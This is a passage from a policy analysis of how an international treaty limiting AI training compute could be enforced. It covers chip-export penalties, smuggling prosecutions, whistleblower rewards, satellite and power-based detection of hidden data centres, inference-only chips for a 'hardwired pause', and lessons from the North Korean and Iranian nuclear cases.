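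The penalty was also much larger than any likely profit. If Applied Materials earned 30 percent on the sales, its gain was about $38 million. The fine then outweighs the gain whenever the chance of punishment is above

38 ÷ 252 ≈ 15 percent

A company that expects regular audits might well put its chance of punishment higher than that. For chip exports, tying the fine to the value of the goods works better than the AI laws' caps because a larger violation brings a larger fine. It would work less well for a training limit because a model may be worth far more than the chips that trained it. A company that expected to gain $5 billion from a run on $600 million of hardware would face a fine of at most $1.2 billion.

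The government can also prosecute a company. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and to pay $95 million to the Commerce Department, plus fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department. Cadence admitted that its employees had transferred sensitive technology to a Chinese university. US officials believe the university uses American technology to build supercomputers for nuclear weapons simulations.

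Both companies had the money to pay and legitimate business to protect. Most smugglers have less of either.

### Prosecutions of smugglers

Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global, a company in Texas. The Department of Justice says that between October 2024 and May 2025 he and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025. By December the investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper, had led to charges against two more men, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025).

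Hsu and his company had received more than $50 million from China, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, according to The Dallas Express. The company also faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. If the authorities take the gain and impose the full fine, smuggling loses money on average when the chance of punishment is above one third. Epoch AI's central guess is that only a quarter of diversion is discovered, and not everyone discovered is prosecuted. Fines alone would probably not deter a smuggler who understood these odds.

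Prison may have more effect. Hsu faced up to ten years when he entered his plea, but sentences can be much shorter. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

About 1,776 of Hsu's chips are believed to have reached China. Though a small part of the total, together they could perform 10^24 FLOP in a week and 10^25 FLOP in a little over two months. A training run of either size could have finished before Hsu pleaded guilty.

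The Supermicro case is much larger and slower. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China, starting around October 2023. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has not pleaded guilty, and the sales manager is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

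Epoch AI points out that Commerce put a hold on shipments to the suspected buyer, a company in Southeast Asia, long before prosecutors announced the charges. In December 2025 a Commerce officer went to inspect the servers. According to the indictment, they were already in China, and Sun lied to the officer. A visit is therefore weak evidence that chips have not been diverted unless the inspector confirms that they are present and working. The location checks discussed earlier would help.

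The charges came 29 months after the scheme allegedly began. The court will not sentence Sun until September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China in about three weeks in spring 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. That is about 29,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. In one place, the servers could have repeated the training of Llama 3.1-405B in less than six weeks, and the charges came ten months after the shipments.

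Prosecutors also pursue small deals. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* describes an alleged scheme worth only $3.89 million over several years, less than Rahman's seven-node network would cost. But export investigators look for goods that cross a border illegally, and a private group training in its own country would have no reason to export its chips.

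### Paying informants

An insider can report a violation long before an investigator would find it, but usually risks a job and perhaps a career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, offsets that risk by paying informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalty it collects in large cases. The programme has helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade, according to an *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that works on AI policy.

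The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would copy this model for export violations. Under the House version, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, an informant whose original information led to a collected fine of more than $1 million would receive 10 to 30 percent of it. Foreigners would qualify, which matters because much of the diversion passes through other countries. Informants could also sue employers that retaliated against them. Violators' fines would fund the programme, so IAPS expects it to pay for itself.

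In a case like Applied Materials', the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. Few employees could earn that much by keeping quiet. Even in a smaller case, if a court fined the owners of Rahman's $1.6 million network twice the value of their chips, an informant would receive between $320,000 and $960,000.

The bill has not become law. A House committee approved its version in April 2026, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). In June it was still awaiting a vote in the full House, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (Whistleblower.law, 2026). It is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders attached to the defence package in December. Unless the House acts before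 this Congress ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

Rahman also recommends whistleblowing as a defence against training on many small sites, where every extra technician is a possible informant. The risk of a report grows with the number of people, just as the risk of discovery grows with the number of sites. The table shows the chance of at least one report within two years if a reward doubles each person's yearly chance of reporting from 2 percent to 4 percent.

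| People who know | Chance of a report without a reward | With a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 15% |
| 10 | 33% | 56% |
| 68 (two at each of 34 sites) | 94% | More than 99% |

The reward makes the most difference to the group of ten. Two close friends will probably keep their secret either way, while an operation with dozens of people is likely to have an informant even without a reward. These figures are illustrative. People who believe in a project may be less willing to betray it than paid employees. A reward could also weaken trust inside the group, because each member would know what the others could earn by informing.

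However, an informant whose reward depends on a collected fine may get nothing, because a group may have spent all its money on chips and a botnet operator abroad may never pay. An authority that wants tips about illegal training should therefore be able to pay rewards from public funds or from the sale of seized chips to a monitored site.

All this works much worse inside a closed state. A technician at a secret government data centre may have no safe way to contact a foreign authority, and the government could punish his family if he did. A right to sue his employer would not help him if the employer controls the courts. He could collect a reward only by leaving, and a foreign agency could not fund it with 10 percent of a fine that the government refuses to pay. The draft treaty's offer of asylum for whistleblowers and their families would probably be worth more to him than money, but he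 would still have to get out of the country.

### Higher costs and some delay

Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, the hardware for a training run like Llama 3.1-405B's would cost between $900 million and $1.2 billion instead of $600 million. The extra cost would be a serious burden for a start-up but a minor one for a large state.

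The delay is harder to measure. Epoch AI calculates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The controls probably explain part of this difference, but American companies also spent more, and Beijing refused some of the chips it could have had.

A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that export controls on chips are self-defeating because they encourage China to build its own. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and he says foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

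His satellite example is a fair warning, but the number of chips shipped is a poor measure of their speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Controls on memory and chipmaking tools therefore seem to slow the replacement he fears. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s also suggests it would pursue its own chips even if Washington sold it more.

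Even so, the controls have not come close to stopping a determined state. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, China obtained about a third of its AI computing power in violation of American law, and it could legally rent more abroad.

### How a treaty with China would change the incentives

Selling smuggled American chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise them online. The Chinese government gains computing power from the trade and has little reason to stop it. If China joined the draft treaty, its police would have to find large groups of chips and move them to monitored sites. They could start with the sellers foreign reporters have already found.

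Smugglers would then face investigators from both the United States and China. If each country had an independent 25 percent chance of catching a shipment, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.75², or 44 percent. That would deter smugglers who cared only about money, if those caught lost their profits and paid fines of twice the gain. Buyers would also want fewer smuggled chips, since they could not use a large group of them openly. China's government would have a stronger reason to cooperate, because American companies would be under the same limit.

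The chips already in the country would be a problem from the first day. Their owners broke no Chinese law by buying them, so many might register them, especially if the treaty protected them and their suppliers from American prosecution. But inspectors would have no reliable total to check the register against. The top and bottom of Epoch AI's range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, ten times as many as a 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP would need. A Chinese government that joined in bad faith could leave the 130,000 chips needed for such a run off the register, and American estimates of smuggling would be far too rough to reveal it.

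## A state that hides a training site

A government that joins a treaty and then cheats has advantages that no company or private group has. It controls its own airspace, power companies and tax records, and it can jail a technician who talks to foreigners. It can also afford the chips. At Rahman's price of $50,000 for an installed H100, 10,000 cost $500 million and 100,000 cost $5 billion. Whether other governments would notice a secret site depends largely on its size.

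In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, tried to find the size at which enforcement stops working. In July they compared the measures in eight proposals for limiting AI, including the draft treaty.

### Three enforcement tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. The authority has to prevent the misuse of monitored chips, keep new chips from reaching unmonitored places, and find chips that are already hidden.

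They expect the authority to manage the first task even under a very low limit. Inspectors at a monitored site can use the same checks as under the draft treaty, and can have the chips switched off if they still have doubts. In the worst case, the operator can cut the power to the whole site from a single point. These measures don't depend on the size of the forbidden training run, although a lower limit covers more sites and costs more to enforce.

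New chips are also fairly easy to control, because few companies can make them. Besides ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. It also needs advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, and TSMC dominates that too. The authority can follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site and stop production if it loses track of any.

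A secret chip factory might become practical if the limit fell so low that simpler chips were enough to exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the sites where people used its chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) supports their ranking, rating new chips as considerably easier to track than chips already sold. It also raises the speculative danger of a new way to make AI chips without huge factories.

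Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail. If the authority controls all new chips, it has to search for the old ones only once, when the treaty starts, but nobody tracked those chips when they were sold. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings and because there are many more ordinary buildings of that size.

### What a site looks like from outside

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Removing that heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Cooling towers next to a small building therefore look odd in a satellite image.

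A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

Electricity records become less useful as the training site gets smaller. AI chips draw roughly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. According to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Investigators looking for a site that large would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and other steady users, but the list of candidates would still be manageable. A 0.1 MW site would be one of millions of similar customers in the United States alone.

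The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to break two of the proposed limits. The times are estimates based on H100s each running at 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 790 years |
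| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Far more of the same | 7 hours | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the authority could find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. For such a site, the calculation is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

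Over 100 days, this comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. A site just small enough to escape notice could therefore break the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days, but it would need eight years to break a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

### How solid the 10,000-chip figure is

The figure rests mainly on one open study by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In his test, the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses are too few to establish how small a site analysts could find. Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, so they may be able to find smaller sites.

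A search also produces false alarms. If a program checks 100,000 buildings of a suitable size and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, the authority's list will include 1,000 buildings that aren't training sites. Under the draft treaty, a country doesn't have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, so inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all. Analysts would have to shorten the list with other evidence before anyone asked for an inspection.

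Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. This could be a serious gap, because a state, unlike a botnet operator, could buy these cards, put them in one building and connect them with fast cables. A million older cards at 10^13 FLOP/s each would match the rated speed of 10,000 H100s. But at 150 watts per card they would draw 150 MW, 15 times as much as the H100s, so satellites and power records would be much more likely to reveal them. Newer cards do more work per watt, so a site built with them would draw less power and be easier to hide.

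A state could also spread its chips over several sites and use low-communication training. Ten sites with 5,000 H100s each would together have the raw speed of 50,000, and each would be too small for satellites to find reliably. If each site had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, the authority would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one. That is higher than the chance of finding a single small site, but still too low if one completed run would be a catastrophe.

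### Chips without a known owner

Sales records can show that chips are missing even when nobody knows where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. (Epoch AI also estimated the world's total in December 2025 at 15.7 million, but in H100-equivalents.) Of the other 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million are in China's share and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

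Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these as well, leaving roughly a million, which they treat as an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is not very reassuring, since a million H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month, but a single evader is unlikely to have collected them all.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about three million of the chips, or just 15 percent, though it looked only for large sites. A government-controlled owner could also report a false location for its chips.

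Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out a state deliberately hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site near the upper end of this range would be difficult to hide, and they stress that there is little research on concealment. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months, much sooner than one of 10,000.

The missing chips would be harder to notice in a larger stock, so Chinese inspectors would have a harder job than American ones. China has obtained about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's estimates of legal and smuggled supply. A hidden site with 100,000 would contain about 5 percent of them. The United States has bought 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022. If it has the same share of the 20.2 million chips, 100,000 would be only 0.7 percent of its stock.

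### Adding independent layers

No single method is reliable enough against a state, so most proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate devices attached to the chips to measure things such as network traffic and power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, inspectors' interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

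A cheat who defeats one layer still has to defeat the others. Tampering with a power meter, for example, does nothing to stop an engineer from reporting it. Suppose three layers have chances of detection of 30, 40 and 50 percent. The violation goes unnoticed only if all three fail, so the combined chance of detection is

1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 79 percent

This holds only if the layers are independent. If they tend to fail in the same cases, the total could be as low as 50 percent, the same as the best layer alone. Layers that depend on people are especially likely to fail together, because a very repressive government reduces the chances of a whistleblower, an honest interview and a well-placed spy all at once. Adding layers also produces more false alarms. If each of the three layers flags an innocent site 5 percent of the time, at least one of them will do so about 14 percent of the time.

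The layers are also much better at monitoring known sites than at finding secret ones. Inspectors can't attach a meter to a chip that they don't know about, and a government running a secret site would not connect its chips to a foreign monitoring system. Against such a site, the authority has to rely on people and on methods that work from outside, several of which need the suspected state's cooperation:

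| Method | What it could reveal | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large cooling equipment | No permission from the suspected state |
| Aircraft and drones | The same equipment in more detail | Access to the airspace |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load | Help from the power company |
| Ground sensors | Vibration and noise, even from underground | A suspected location, and access to the area |
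| Whistleblowers and spies | What the site is for | People inside who can report safely |

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that combining satellite images with electricity records narrows the search because the two are independent. That is probably right for a site disguised as an ordinary building, which could still draw a suspicious amount of power. The two are less independent for false alarms, because an innocent factory with large cooling towers is also likely to use a lot of electricity.

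They did not study how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. This may be the hardest part when a government is cheating, because the officials who are supposed to find the site may be the ones hiding it.

### Inspections that expose secrets

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections to settle doubtful cases. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections would also have given each side a chance to spy on the other. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

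A writer in War on the Rocks, a website on military strategy, uses this dispute as a warning for AI. The writer considers an agreement that would require the United States and China only to declare and monitor large training runs, not limit them. Even this would give each side's inspectors valuable information about the other.

The difficulty of enforcement depends on how easily inspectors can separate forbidden activity from permitted activity. A missile silo has one purpose, and satellites can count silos. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to look closely at what is inside and may see trade secrets while doing so. A large AI data centre is in between because it is easy to see, but the same chips may serve chatbot customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

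To find out whether a training run stayed below the limit, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they have been computing. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, which sites work for the military and how its best AI company organises training. Even reports of total usage may show, over time, how often a company runs experiments, and a rival may later use better AI to learn more from the same reports.

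The writer mainly argues that giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but exposes more secrets. Restricting what they may see protects the secrets but leaves doubt, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. The writer proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should show inspectors whether the inspected country is complying and nothing else. The country should also be able to check what information has left the site. The writer admits that whether such a system could withstand a determined state is conjecture.

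The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, calls the same conflict the "transparency-security tradeoff" and lists some partial solutions. In confidential computing, both sides agree on a program, each supplies secret data, and they learn only the result. The newest chips can already do this, but probably not securely enough to resist every state. Another option is to add tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing sites. These show how heavily the chips are used and how much data they exchange, but not what they are calculating. Rival states could also build and guard a neutral data centre together.

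Experts disagree widely about how feasible it is to build stronger checks into the chips. The board reports that optimists expect production at scale within two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The most pessimistic experts think that checks good enough for use between states are impossible.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to let inspectors see almost everything. American and Chinese officials would work inside the leading AI companies and could read staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could probably enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. But each government would have to let its main rival inspect its most valuable companies.

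A broad ban requires less of this access than a detailed rule. If nearly all large training is illegal, inspectors mostly need to know whether a site is training at all, and slow cables and a power meter may be enough. If training is legal up to 10^27 FLOP, they have to add up the operations in each run and check that nobody has split one run into two. The draft treaty's low limit makes hidden sites harder to find but may make inspections of declared sites less intrusive.

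Secrecy also makes it harder to interpret a refusal. Suppose the authority thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a building is an illegal training site and asks to inspect it. A guilty government would refuse 95 percent of the time. If an innocent government would also refuse half the time to protect military secrets, a refusal raises the authority's estimate only to

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 17 percent

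Few governments would impose sanctions, let alone bomb a building, over a 17 percent chance that a state is hiding a training site. If inspections were narrow enough that innocent governments refused them only 5 percent of the time, a refusal would raise the estimate to 68 percent. Inspections that protect secrets can therefore improve enforcement as well as make a treaty easier to sign.

### The hardwired pause

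The October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause" would reduce the monitoring that a treaty needs. For about ten years, all new chips would be inference-only. Governments would register and monitor the old chips only until the new ones had replaced them.

Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the researchers, explained to Nautilus that the new chips would restrict operations that training requires but inference does not. The chips could also block any model that had not passed safety tests. Krueger (2026), another of the researchers, points out in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that such chips would be useless for advancing AI even if someone stole or smuggled them. The authority would then worry far less about where new chips went. A cheating state would have to hide existing chips or build a secret factory.

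Manufacturers could go further and build a single model permanently into a chip. The Toronto start-up Taalas has already done this with the HC1, which it announced in February 2026. The chip contains Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B and produces about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, according to Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained*. Putting a new model into the design takes about two months, which is a drawback today because customers soon want a better model. If nobody could train a better one, the chips would stay useful for years.

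Less specialised chips may be easier to misuse. Before the proposal, Scher and Thiergart (2025) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that people could probably adapt some existing inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. They thought designers could make suitable chips in one to four years but would have to make them especially bad at training. They also expected evaders to work hard to overcome the restrictions. Even the HC1 accepts small sets of extra parameters that adjust its built-in model.

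Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because much of its computation is inference. A state could generate the model's attempts at problems on inference-only chips and use its few hidden training chips only to update the model. Locking the inference-only chips to approved models would prevent this, because every update creates a new, unapproved model. The lock may therefore matter as much as leaving training operations out of the chips.

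### Would the pause catch a cheating state?

The researchers are trying to stop training runs that advance the frontier, which are much larger than 10^24 FLOP. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who worked on the proposal, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. In Mint, he, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write that training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. That is above the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site is possible, so the pause should be much easier to enforce at first than the draft treaty.

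But the plan needs a nearly complete count of the old chips. Krueger says the researchers' analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of them. If he is right, at most about 20,000 of the 20.2 million chips would be missing, compared with Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of a million. Both figures could be right, because Krueger is describing what governments could achieve, while Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is based on what public sources can show. Even 20,000 H100s in one place could pass 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half, although they would need nearly four years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

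Fithian is confident because buying expensive equipment creates many records. A business that buys $10 million of computers reports them to the tax authority because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. This argument is convincing for American companies but much weaker for a government, which can leave its own purchases unrecorded and decides who may see everyone else's tax records. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China, more than 30 times the shortfall that Krueger expects. 99.9 percent looks unachievable unless the Chinese government helped to find them.

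Until the old chips are gone, inspectors also have to check that those chips are only running models rather than training them. A reader commenting on *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of their paper, objects that allowing inference makes monitoring harder, because a busy data centre is no longer suspicious. Fithian and his colleagues reply in Mint that a cheat would have to disguise training as inference on an enormous number of chips for a long time. Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools are unfinished.

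Better algorithms may shorten the pause. Suppose a run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume for recent progress, the same run will need fewer than 10,000 after

log 10 / log 3 = 2.1 years

Satellites might then miss the site even if nobody disguised it. Rahman expects efficiency to grow by only 50 percent a year under a treaty that restricts research. At that rate, the run would stay above 10,000 chips for 5.7 years, and one that needs 500,000 today would stay above that level for 9.6 years. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if algorithmic progress slows sharply. The Berkeley researchers accept that the length of the pause depends on this progress. Banning the production of training chips would do little by itself to stop people from thinking of better methods.

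They concede other weaknesses too. Governments would have to watch chip factories strictly, and politicians might lose patience long before ten years had passed. The companies that own today's best models would face no new competitors, so regulators would have to stop them from exploiting their position. Scientists would lose unrestricted access to training chips, although the researchers suggest internationally run "scientific preserves" where scientists could use some chips for declared projects. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody trained a frontier model there.

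Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. The researchers assume that both the United States and China want to pause, if each can verify what the other is doing. The United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in an agreement, but Holliday does not expect a unilateral pause to last ten years. If either country openly continued, Fithian thinks other countries could slow it down considerably by withholding parts of the chip supply chain. He thinks forcing a superpower to stop would be much harder than getting it to agree.

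## Iran and North Korea: sanctions, inspections and force

After finding a hidden training site, other governments would still have to make its owner stop. They have dealt with this kind of problem longest in the case of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check their nuclear material. North Korea and Iran both broke their obligations to the agency, and both came under heavy sanctions. North Korea now has dozens of warheads. Iran is not known to have any, but the United States and Israel have bombed its nuclear sites in two wars, and inspectors no longer know where its enriched uranium is.

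### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't admit inspectors under a full agreement until 1992. It told the inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, one of the two usual bomb materials, and had done so only once. The IAEA concluded from samples taken at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. American satellite images also showed two sites that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste. The IAEA demanded access to them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty.

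The inspectors had caught the lie within a year, but deciding how to respond was much harder. The US government considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994 but negotiated instead, because a war would have put Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, in great danger. North Korea had suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and now froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

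In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. The fuel deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the treaty. It said the withdrawal would take effect the next day because it had served the rest of its notice ten years earlier. In October 2006, 45 months later, it tested its first bomb.

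The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the test. By the end of 2017, after five more tests, it had banned most of North Korea's exports and capped its oil imports. South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korea's exports fell by 86 percent in 2018. Despite the sanctions, the weapons programme kept growing. Analysts cited in LiFO's *Βόρεια Κορέα* say North Korea has about 50 warheads, and South Korea's president has warned that it may be making enough material for 10 to 20 more each year.

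The IAEA has had no access to North Korea since 2009 and monitors it by satellite. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the agency saw a new extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant being built between mid-September and late October. The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had already described a "very serious" increase in the country's ability to make weapons. The agency can still detect the expansion, but it has no means of stopping it.

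The sanctions on North Korea had two weaknesses that would matter for an AI treaty. First, they depended on the cooperation of China and Russia. China accounts for more than 90 percent of North Korea's recorded trade and has never wanted to push its neighbour into collapse, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored violations. Second, the UN sanctions came more than three years after North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by then it had a bomb to bargain with. Experts cited by The Straits Times think it now wants recognition as a nuclear state so that it can demand an end to the sanctions. A government may decide to wait out sanctions if it expects them to be lifted while it keeps its weapons.

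### The limits in the Iran deal

Iran stayed in the NPT while building undeclared enrichment plants. An exile group revealed the largest, at Natanz, in 2002. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused.

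At first these measures failed. Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, increased from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. The pressure increased sharply in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. In 2013 Iranians elected a president who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, and two years later Iran signed a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany.

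The negotiators designed the Iran nuclear deal around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two or three months, and they wanted at least a year.

| | Highest level before the deal | Limit under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
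| Enrichment | 20% | 3.67% |
| Estimated breakout time | 2 to 3 months | At least a year |

The limit of 3.67 percent is far below the 90 percent of weapons-grade uranium, but reaching it takes most of the work of reaching 90 percent. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are the useful kind, uranium-235, and enrichment means removing the others. A plant has to remove roughly 800 of the 993 others to reach 3.67 percent, about 988 to reach 60 percent, and 992 to reach 90 percent. A country with a stock at 60 percent has therefore done nearly all the work of making weapons-grade uranium.

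The deal also gave inspectors a procedure for entering suspicious undeclared sites within 24 days. That delay is acceptable for uranium, because traces can remain in a building for years, but it would be much too slow for AI chips, which their owner could use and then truck away before inspectors arrived.

On May 8, 2018, the United States left the deal and began to restore sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits one after another. It began enriching to 60 percent in 2021, and by 2024 the US Secretary of State put the breakout time at one or two weeks. The deal's one-year breakout margin, designed to protect the other countries against Iranian cheating, did not protect them against an American withdrawal.

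The deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran still worked in 2025. Russia and China can veto new sanctions, so the negotiators had reversed the usual procedure. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The draft AI treaty lets the United States and China block inspections of themselves, and a similar reversal might help. But Russia and China rejected the snapback as invalid, and a rule can't force a great power to apply sanctions it opposes.

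### Bombing and the loss of inspections

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States started a second war with strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but nobody has negotiated new nuclear limits.

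The bombing did a lot of damage. Grossi told the Security Council on October 28 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). If the only measure is whether Iran is enriching uranium at its known plants, force achieved more in a few weeks than sanctions had in a decade.

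However, the IAEA lost most of its knowledge of the programme. Its inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the first strikes. They have not entered the bombed sites since, and they can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). That would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of it are still at one site. The agency has also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Satellites might miss a small new enrichment plant, so the absence of visible rebuilding is only moderately reassuring.

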